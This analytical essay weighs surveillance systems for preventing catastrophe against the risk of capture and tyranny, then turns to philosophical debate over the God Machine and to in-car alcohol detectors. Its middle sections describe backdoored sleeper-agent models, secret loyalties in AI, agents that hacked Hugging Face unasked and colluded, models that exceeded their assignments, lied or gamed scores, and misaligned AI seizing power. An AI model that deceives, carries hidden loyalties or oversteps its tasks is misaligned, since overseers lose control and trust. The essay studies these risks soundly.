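A surveillance system built to stop an easy nuclear bomb would still exist if the bomb turned out to be impossible. The main objection to building one runs as follows:

1. A system able to stop any catastrophic act can also stop many other acts, such as a strike or an election campaign.
2. Someone decides which acts it stops.
3. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to enforce their decisions, and those people could refuse. AI removes the need for them.
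4. Whoever captures the system could therefore control everyone else completely, and never lose that control.

The first premise is true only of some measures. No one can break up a strike with ultraviolet lamps, but software that monitors people closely enough to detect an unknown weapon could also identify who is organising a protest. The generality that makes Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon useful against unexpected threats would also make it useful to a dictator.

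### Who really sets the rules?

Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues want rule changes to require the agreement of few parties, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. But this also means that anyone who wants to misuse the treaty has few people to bribe, threaten or replace.

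The people who set the rules on paper may not be the ones who control the system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to seize power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025):

- **Open loyalty.** A president or general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. Military robots could pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
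- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves, and use it to plan, develop weapons and break into computers before anyone can respond.

A secret loyalty in the AI would be especially dangerous in a system of prevention. Even if a government put an independent board in charge, the board would have control only until the loyalty took effect.

Experiments partly support this worry. In January 2024, a team led by Anthropic researchers described models it had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But auditors can sometimes find hidden behaviour like this. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals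 or training data. An outside auditor who can only ask the model questions may therefore miss a secret loyalty.

### Can machines replace the people who refuse?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how police and soldiers limit a government. A government can't treat them, or the people they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but elite units refused, and the coup collapsed.

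However, refusal often fails. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Human staff do constrain rulers, but there is no historical reason to think they do so reliably.

They also make repression expensive. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million, about one for every 60 citizens. By the previous section's figures, the High-tech Panopticon would need one officer for every 400 people, and perhaps almost none if AI could do the officers' work too.

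The third premise holds only if the machines obey. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, and governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI. An AI system that refused illegal orders could be a better check than a soldier, since nobody can threaten its family. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove the refusal, so the check would depend on the few people who control retraining instead of on thousands of soldiers.

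### Would the control last?

Dictators die, their heirs disagree about what they wanted, officials drift away from the founding ideology, and foreign armies invade. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky discussed the idea that advanced AI could make a society stable for billions of years. He admitted that his case for it was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

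Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AI systems don't age, so they would not need successors. An institution could store its goals in many places and repair any copy that differed from the rest. If it kept three copies, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of a particular error in a given year, and went by the majority, the chance of the error prevailing would be about three in a million. For cases the founders had not foreseen, the institution could consult AI systems that understood the goals in depth.

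This claim is about what is possible, and it depends on two conditions. First, the institution has to be strong enough to resist every outside challenger, so a captured national system would not qualify while powerful rivals remained. Second, it needs AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, which nobody yet knows how to build. A dictator who took power before solving that problem might lose power to his own AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use people to control it at the same time.

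The fourth premise is therefore the least certain. But tyranny doesn't have to last for millions of years to be terrible, and a regime that used AI to prevent revolts could outlast any past dictatorship even if it didn't fully meet either condition.

### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tried to take it. Governments and markets serve people fairly well now, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need people's labor. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, these institutions could prosper while ordinary people became poorer and less influential.

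States that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if most state revenue comes from taxes on AI companies.

A system for preventing catastrophes could speed up the gradual loss of human influence over government, through steps that would each be sensible on their own. Officials might let AI sort through the warnings because there are too many for people to read, then let it act on them because people are too slow. Later they might let it revise the rules, which few people would still understand. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, in which citizens can no longer influence how they are governed. Safeguards against a coup would not help, because nobody would have seized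 power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, with no strikes, protest movements or political conflict to counter it. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so resistance could begin long before they become powerless. He calls a sudden upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

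The public revolt against the seat-belt interlock supports Jedlička, but the government needed those drivers as voters, workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated his objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder to organise. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. It probably has the best chance early on, while the economy still depends on human labour.

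### When the purpose widens

Officials often find new uses for a system once they have it. When Singapore introduced a contact-tracing app in 2020, the government promised to use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 it acknowledged that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, it passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes. In Britain, a local council used surveillance powers in 2008 to follow a family it suspected of lying about its address to get a child into a popular school. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

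Neither case led to tyranny, and publicity and the law imposed some limits in both. They are still a warning, because the new purposes seemed reasonable to the officials involved. Police who already had data that could solve a murder would find it hard to explain to the victim's family why they would not use it.

Technical progress can also weaken the means of prevention. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. To give the same protection, their proposed treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year, about half a chip after three and a fifth of a chip after four, by which point inspectors would have to consider powerful gaming computers.

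Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to monitor home computers, and doubt that it is possible. But enforcing their ban on research would still mean watching researchers, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Watching those people is far better than watching everyone, though it would be hard on them.

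### When the same mistake reaches everyone

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The software was meant to protect those computers, but it could do so much damage because it had deep access to all of them and updated them at almost the same time.

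If a centralised measure is captured or fails, every country that relies on it is exposed at once. Suppose a hundred countries each run their own system, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, one system fails each year, and the other countries can help. If they all rely on one system with the same 1 percent chance, most years pass without a failure, but when one happens, no country is left to help. Separate systems are therefore much safer against harms that a country can recover from with outside help, but worse against a weapon that needs only one gap, because at least one system fails in most years.

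Testing each update on a few machines first would prevent many such accidents, but it works less well for faults that appear only in an emergency. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that this was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Staff like Petrov catch mistakes and refuse bad orders, so a government that replaces them with AI may lose both protections.

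### When the AI operator does not do as it is told

An AI system could run the means of prevention badly even if honest people set its rules and nobody tampered with it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face though no one had asked them to. In the British government's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment far more often than an earlier model did, so more capable models don't necessarily follow instructions better.

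Scher and colleagues also report that some current models lie to their users, and some find ways to score well on a task without doing what the developers wanted. The second problem would be dangerous in a security system. Such a system could leave attacks unrecorded if its operators judged it by the number it failed to stop, or report innocent people if they judged it by the number of plots it uncovered.

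Faults in an AI model are hard to correct. Engineers can fix an ordinary program by finding the faulty line and changing it, but they have to retrain an AI model and test whether the behaviour has gone. The model may then behave differently in situations the tests did not cover.

Measures that keep an AI obedient can make its capture more dangerous. A system that always obeys its operators would help them carry out a coup if ordered to, but one that can refuse may also do so when it has misunderstood the situation. One compromise is an AI that can refuse to act but never resists being switched off. This prevents the worst kind of disobedience, though a refusal at the wrong moment could still let an attack through.

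### Is the protection worth the risk?

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year. A powerful system of prevention would cut it to 0.1 percent, but would add a 0.3 percent chance each year of lasting tyranny. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either risk. If the yearly risks r stay constant and exclude each other, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is

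1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰

where r is the sum of the two.

| Measure | Catastrophe, per year | Lasting tyranny, per year | Either within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% | 22% |
| Powerful system | 0.1% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Powerful system with safeguards that halve the risk of tyranny | 0.1% | 0.15% | 12% |
| Weaker measure that is hard to misuse | 0.3% | 0.01% | 14% |

The powerful system reduces the risk of catastrophe over 50 years from 22 percent to about 5 percent, but it adds a risk of tyranny of about 14 percent, so the total risk falls by only four percentage points. The weaker measure lowers the total risk more, even though it prevents only half as many catastrophes.

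The comparison also depends on which outcome is worse. If lasting tyranny is h times as bad as the catastrophe, the yearly gain from the powerful system is proportional to

0.4 − 0.3h

so the system is worth having only if h is below about 1.3. Someone who is thinking of human extinction may put h well below 1, because people living under a tyranny are at least alive and might one day be free. Someone who is thinking of a disaster that only just meets Bostrom's definition of devastation may put it far above 1, because civilization could recover from that. This is probably the main reason why people who agree about the facts can disagree about surveillance.

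The table assumes no risk of tyranny without the system, which favours doing nothing. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", including centralised computing, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers, but they believe the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. If the yearly risk of tyranny were 0.4 percent without the treaty and 0.2 percent with it, the treaty would reduce both dangers and there would be no trade-off.

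They are right to compare the treaty with what would happen without it, but their argument is hard to reconcile with their other views. A company can rule through a superintelligence only if the superintelligence obeys, and they think developers are not on track to build one that does. If there were a 10 percent chance that it obeyed, and a 50 percent chance that its owners would then seize power, this risk of tyranny would be 5 percent. They think the present course most likely leads to extinction, which is a stronger reason for the treaty than authoritarianism. Less capable AI could also help someone seize power, and the treaty would leave existing systems in use.

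### Divided keys

Two officers have to act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile. This protects against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. Dividing control over a system of prevention would similarly do little good if one person could still change its rules.

Suppose each keyholder has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt when someone proposes a misuse, and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable or obstructive in a real emergency.

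| Keys needed | Chance that misuse succeeds | Chance that a proper use fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys improves on a single key in both respects. Requiring all three almost rules out misuse, but the system would then fail in one emergency out of seven. (Buterin's chip scheme needs all three signatures, but there the emergency response is to withhold one, so a missing signatory stops the chips and doesn't stop the protection.)

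The calculation assumes that the keyholders are independent. If there is a 2 percent chance that a single government gains influence over all of them, the chance of misuse is at least 2 percent however many keys there are. Three bodies that all rely on the same AI adviser could have the same problem.

### Seeing only violations, and letting others check

Monitoring does not have to reveal everything it examines. Arms-control researchers have developed instruments called information barriers, which measure an object and show inspectors only a green or red light, indicating whether it is a real nuclear warhead without revealing how it works. Software that monitors people could similarly report only matches with a list of dangerous activities and delete all other data.

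A system that identifies only people whose activities match a list would stop a curious official from reading private messages, but a government could still add "organising a strike" to the list and get the organisers' names. The list therefore needs at least as much protection as the data, and ideally the public should be able to read it. But publishing the full list would tell attackers what to avoid.

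Publishing the design lets outsiders look for faults and hidden functions. They also need to confirm that the system in use matches the published design, which is difficult for a network of secret installations. Even a complete copy of an AI model does not show what the model will do in a crisis. Open designs therefore work best for simple devices, such as an instrument with two lights.

### Expiry dates

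If a power expires unless the legislature renews it, it can't continue through neglect. The US Congress set expiry dates for parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly renewed the other two, which lapsed in 2020. The expiry dates forced a debate but removed very few powers, perhaps because no politician wants to be responsible for the next attack.

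Time limits can still be valuable if the danger is temporary. Suppose a good defence against a dangerous technology arrives after ten years. In the example above, running the powerful system for another forty years would then add an 11 percent risk of tyranny without preventing anything. Scher and colleagues set no end date for their treaty. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they leave the exact conditions open. A fixed date could end the protection too early, but an open condition may let the people who hold the power decide when the danger is over.

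An expiry date built into hardware is harder to ignore than one in a law. A system that needs regular renewal, as Buterin's chips would, stops working unless its keyholders renew it. But whoever captured the keyholders would also control the renewals, and might be able to replace the hardware.

### Rival operators

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that AI companies share their best systems with a range of institutions. If three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, a secret loyalty in one company's product affects only that third. Courts, legislators and opposition parties with access to equally good AI could notice a plot they would otherwise miss.

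Independence is again the difficulty, because three suppliers may build on the same underlying model or train on much of the same data. AI systems might also cooperate against the people who had them monitor each other. The supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face incident worked together, which is a bad sign for any plan to have one copy of a model guard another. Human auditors could check for such cooperation, but only if they can keep up with it.

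Rivalry between countries protects against a worldwide tyranny, since no government can lock in its rule while others are strong enough to resist. But it also encourages governments to hand more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind. A government that keeps human officers so that someone can refuse an order would accept a military disadvantage. It would be much more likely to keep them if its rivals agreed to do the same and let inspectors check.

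## Is something lost when people cannot do wrong?

Even a prevention system that worked perfectly and that nobody could capture would take away people's ability to do certain kinds of wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether that loss matters. Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine such a system in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, and most of the debate has been about their example.

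The God Machine is a hypothetical computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind or makes them forget the idea, within nanoseconds and without their noticing. It ignores smaller wrongs such as petty theft. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so the machine may do it only to prevent something worse.

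Persson and Savulescu argue that the machine takes away little freedom beyond what the law already does, because the state already punishes serious crimes. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as writing that any further loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". The comparison with law is imperfect, since people can break a law and accept the punishment. Persson and Savulescu later concede that the machine removes the *ability* to commit these crimes as well as the freedom, but they think the horror of the crimes justifies it.

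Persson and Savulescu also favour moral enhancement by drugs or other biomedical means, but say that the God Machine is not an example. As they use the term, moral enhancement strengthens someone's motivation to do what is right, perhaps by making them feel more sympathy when they have reason to. The machine leaves a would-be murderer's character unchanged. The philosopher John Harris accuses them of contradiction in *Moral Blindness* (2016), because in 2008 they had called for enhancement strong enough to "ensure" that nobody used weapons of mass destruction. In *Enharrisment* (2016), they answer that they were talking about two different things. The distinction is sound, but it leaves them with a practical problem. Better motives would reduce the number of attackers, which barely helps if the weapon is easy to use. The machine would stop every attacker, but they doubt that anyone will build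 it in the foreseeable future, if ever.

### The freedom to fall

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made human beings able to resist temptation, "though free to fall". Harris adopted the phrase for his main objection, which goes back to *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He thinks being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong, and that someone who can't do wrong has not made that choice. Harris would rather rely on education and upbringing, or on anything that helps people think better in general.

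Persson and Savulescu reply with an example based on Harry Frankfurt's work. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You think it over and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism never operates. You seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else, although you could not have decided otherwise. Similarly, someone who chooses to stay in a room stays there freely, even if the door is locked and they don't know it.

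Harris objects that people can lose something without ever noticing. If a government secretly cancels your passport and you never try to travel, you are still less free than you thought. If the machine erased his ability to speak Italian while he slept, he would have lost something even if he never needed the language again.

Frankfurt's example is about whether someone deserves credit for a decision, while Harris's are about whether losing an option makes someone worse off, so both can be right. But a passport is valuable because travel is worthwhile, and it is much harder to say what anyone loses by being unable to torture a child. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why people should know good and evil "when it costs so much". They add that people could still learn from smaller wrongs.

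Harris also doubts that anyone could trust the machine, because it would have to think for itself. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for future children to have neither. Sparrow (2014), in *Better living through chemistry*, makes a related objection that applies even if the machine never misbehaves. He relies on the idea that people are unfree when someone else has power over them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

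Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. The assembly would decide borderline cases, but there would be permanent lists of prohibited and permitted acts, with killing and torturing innocent people among the prohibited ones. If members were about to change either list, the machine would stop them. This would prevent a wicked majority from changing the lists, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in them. If one generation defined "innocent" badly, its successors could not even decide to change the definition.

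### Little Alex

Michael Hauskeller bases his objection on Anthony Burgess's 1962 novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a teenager who enjoys violence, undergoes a treatment that makes him feel sick whenever he contemplates hurting someone. He becomes harmless, but many readers feel that the state has done something terrible to him. The argument drawn from this reaction is roughly as follows:

1. Being able to choose between good and evil is valuable in itself.
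2. A treatment that makes evil impossible removes that ability.
3. The treatment therefore destroys something valuable, even if it only improves how people behave.

John Danaher rejects the first premise. He thinks moral freedom is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", which makes good acts better and bad acts worse without being good in itself. Suppose acting freely doubles an act's value, so that a kindness worth 10 becomes worth 20 and a cruelty worth −10 becomes worth −20. If Alex commits three cruelties for every kindness, the total is −20 without freedom and −40 with it, so his freedom makes things worse.

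Hauskeller could reply that a kindness is worth 20 only if Alex could have been cruel instead. The argument then depends again on Frankfurt's example. If people can deserve full credit without having had an alternative, preventing the cruelties does not reduce the value of the kindness.

Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement has to undermine freedom. That is plausible for a drug that makes people more sympathetic but still leaves them to weigh their reasons, and much less plausible for Alex's treatment or the God Machine.

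Some of the discomfort about Alex comes from side effects rather than his loss of choice. The treatment ruins his enjoyment of Beethoven and leaves him unable to defend himself when former victims attack him. A more precise treatment could avoid both effects, so the reaction to his story is weaker evidence for the first premise than it seems.

### Does the machine make sense?

In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young (2020) questions whether the machine is intelligible, given how philosophers usually connect beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a man intends to poison his aunt because he wants her money and believes poison will get it. If the machine deletes only the intention, the desire and the belief remain and may produce the intention again. If it deletes those too, it changes him much more than Savulescu and Persson say it would. He also knows that the machine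 exists, and it is unclear whether anyone can intend to do something they know is impossible.

The best reply is that people often forget what they were about to do while still wanting to do it. The machine could cause such lapses as often as necessary. Such a machine therefore seems conceivable, though it might have to interrupt a determined poisoner's thoughts for much of the day.

Young also argues that people could no longer take credit for refraining from terrible crimes, because nobody would know whether the machine had intervened. The machine could solve this by notifying people afterwards, although some would not welcome learning that they had been about to commit such a crime. Most people also deserve little credit for not murdering anyone, since they never wanted to.

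### Defeating the attempt instead of the decision

Unlike the God Machine, which changes what a person decides, a lock or a vaccine only makes the attempt fail. Someone who releases a pathogen among immune people has still weighed the reasons, made a choice and acted on it. He can regret it, and a court can convict him. As *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out, people who lose only their freedom of action may keep their immoral motives but be unable to act on them.

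| Objection | God Machine | Car that won't start for a drunk driver | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overrides a decision | Yes | No | No |
| It obscures who deserves credit or blame | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly |
| It needs private information | Thoughts | Alcohol level | At most, vaccination records |
| It removes an option | Yes | Yes | The act stays possible, but its effect does not follow |
| An operator could extend it to other acts | Easily | Perhaps, with new software | No |

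Hauskeller's argument and the puzzle about deleting intentions largely stop applying when the measure acts from outside the person, because the person can still choose. Harris's point about lost options and Sparrow's point about power still apply, but both depend on the particular measure. For example, nobody has power over a would-be attacker merely because his neighbours are immune.

Privacy is also a much smaller problem. Persson and Savulescu are not troubled by a mind-reading machine, because billions of people are comfortable with a God who knows their thoughts. The comparison is weak, since believers do not expect a government official to have access to what God knows.

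Rich identifies a reason why the car makes blame less clear. Without the device, a careful person who has had two glasses of wine leaves the car at home. With it, she can get in and let the car test whether she is fit to drive. If it does not start, she looks like someone who wanted to drive drunk. A court can therefore infer less about guilt from an attempt once people know that the device will stop them. This problem does not arise for mass murder, because nobody would try to release a deadly pathogen as a way of checking whether doing so is permitted.

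### What would the alcohol detector cost?

Rich lists the drawbacks of making crimes impossible and applies them to in-car alcohol detection. He notes that American law recognises no right to commit a crime, so a drunk driver could not complain in court about losing the opportunity. But people tolerate some strict laws only because the police enforce them loosely, and several American states have banned speed traps or red-light cameras. Perfect enforcement also magnifies the faults of a badly written rule. A device that enforced a speed limit would slow down every driver who could safely go faster.

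Drunk driving is serious enough to justify prevention, although the danger varies greatly with how much the driver has drunk. Rich cites nearly 10,000 American road deaths in 2010 that involved a driver over the legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08. More than 6,000 of them involved a driver above 0.15, so a detector set at that level would address most of these deaths and annoy far fewer people. Rich recommends setting it slightly below 0.08, so that most people stopped by measurement error will have been drinking. He acknowledges that this reverses the principle that it is better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person, but argues that being unable to drive home is much less serious than a criminal conviction.

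His concern for privacy conflicts with his concern for fairness. A detector that kept no records would protect privacy best, but a sober driver whose car would not start would have no evidence of the error. If the detector keeps records, they reveal the driver's drinking habits, which would interest insurers, advertisers and the police. Manufacturers could also add a location tracker to the device.

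A rule that allows no exceptions can also cause harm. Rich imagines a man who is over the limit and is the only person available to drive his pregnant wife to hospital. If his car blocks drunk drivers, an override button would help him, but other drunk drivers would press it too. Suppose one drunk trip in 10,000 kills someone, and one blocked driver in 10,000 has an emergency in which driving has a 20 percent chance of saving a life. For every 10,000 blocked drivers, the button saves 0.2 lives. If more than 2,000 of them press it without good reason, it causes more deaths than it prevents.

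Rich's two other worries are not serious for drunk driving. The first is that punishing criminals teaches the public what society considers wrong, and that lesson is lost if nobody can commit the crime. But courts would still punish people who drove after taking other drugs or found a way around the detector. The second is that trials let the public debate whether a law is just, but few people think drunk driving should be legal.

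Ordinary policing restricts freedom too. At the sobriety checkpoints Rich mentions, about 99 drivers lose time and some privacy for every one the police arrest. The police can also choose to set up checkpoints in poor neighbourhoods, whereas a detector in every car applies to all drivers equally. Preventing the crime spares would-be offenders and their families the consequences of prison. If the detector worked well, most people might be freer with it than they are now.

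No detector can yet identify drunk drivers accurately enough without some action by the driver, so the federal rule requiring the technology is still overdue in 2026. When Rich wrote in 2013, developers hoped that carmakers would voluntarily install such detectors within eight to ten years. Breath-tube interlocks already exist, but Rich thought that making every driver blow into a tube was too intrusive to be politically acceptable. A detector that needed no action from the driver would therefore make the mandate tolerable. Opponents call the device a "kill switch", but in 2023 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to cut off the mandate's funding.

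### A right to violate the law?

The legal scholar Timo Rademacher asked in the title of a 2020 article whether new technologies create a need for a "right to violate the law". Such a right would have to mean that the state must leave people able to break the law and hold them responsible if they do. It could not sensibly mean freedom from punishment, because that would make the law optional.

A general right to violate the law goes too far. Airports search passengers for weapons before they board, and hardly anyone thinks the state should instead let hijackers make their attempt and prosecute them afterwards. Potential victims have rights too. If the right to violate the law covered murder, it would protect the murderer's choice at the expense of every choice the victim would have made.

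A narrower version of this concern already exists in American law. Under the First Amendment, courts strongly disfavour "prior restraint", which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. Rich points out that software blocking illegal material online would be a prior restraint in the most literal sense, and would probably block some lawful speech too. The doctrine protects people's ability to speak first and argue about legality later, because officials make mistakes about what to forbid. The same reasoning could apply to other acts where the state is likely to make that mistake.

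### Mass murder and civil disobedience

Prevention is easiest to justify for mass murder. Nobody needs to see a mass murder to learn that it is wrong, the rule against it does not need to evolve, and a trial cannot bring back the dead. Even if the ability to commit mass murder has some value to people who never use it, that value is tiny compared with the lives of the victims, so Harris's objection would have to be extraordinarily strong to justify leaving mass murder possible.

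A measure for preventing mass murder can still be too broad. In February 2020, researchers in Seattle tested samples from a flu study for the new coronavirus without the approval that regulators required, and found that the virus was already spreading locally. A system that made all unauthorised work on dangerous viruses impossible might have stopped them, whereas clean air and vaccines would not have, because those act only against infection.

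Civil disobedience is the opposite case, because its value depends on people being able to break the law. In 1960 four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. Many who followed their example were arrested for trespass, and the protests helped end segregation. If the door had opened only for customers the lunch counter was willing to serve, the sit-in could not have happened.

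Suppose a share b of all violations are beneficial, and each does g times as much good as an ordinary violation does harm. Preventing every violation is worthwhile only if

g < (1 − b) / b

If 1 percent of trespasses are protests, preventing all trespass does more harm than good when the average protest does more than 99 times as much good as an ordinary trespass does harm. That is quite plausible, because most trespasses do little harm and the sit-ins helped to change the lives of millions. For mass murder, the share of cases that do good is essentially zero, so no realistic benefit from those cases would make prevention a mistake.

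Lawbreakers also give courts the chance to strike down unjust laws. Rich's examples include Mildred and Richard Loving, whose conviction for marrying led the Supreme Court to overturn Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967. But people can sometimes challenge a law without breaking it. In 1948 California's highest court struck down a similar ban in a case brought by a couple who had been refused a marriage licence. They could sue because they knew who had stopped them and why. Rich fears that people blocked by a machine may not know that a government is responsible, or even that they have lost an option. A duty to tell people why a machine has stopped them, and to let them challenge it in court, would answer much of this objection.

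It would not replace protest, since the Greensboro students wanted to persuade the public as well as a judge. There is little need to prevent a peaceful trespass, because a court can deal with it afterwards. But a permanent barrier could preserve an unjust rule long after most people would have abandoned it.

Some cases combine both problems. In 1969 Daniel Ellsberg secretly photocopied the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that showed how American governments had misled the public. Computer security good enough to stop every thief would also stop a whistleblower like him. That is acceptable when the files are instructions for making a pathogen, because a single leak could kill millions and nobody could undo it. The public has much more to lose from perfect secrecy when the files show that a government has lied, so an independent inspector needs to be able to open them.
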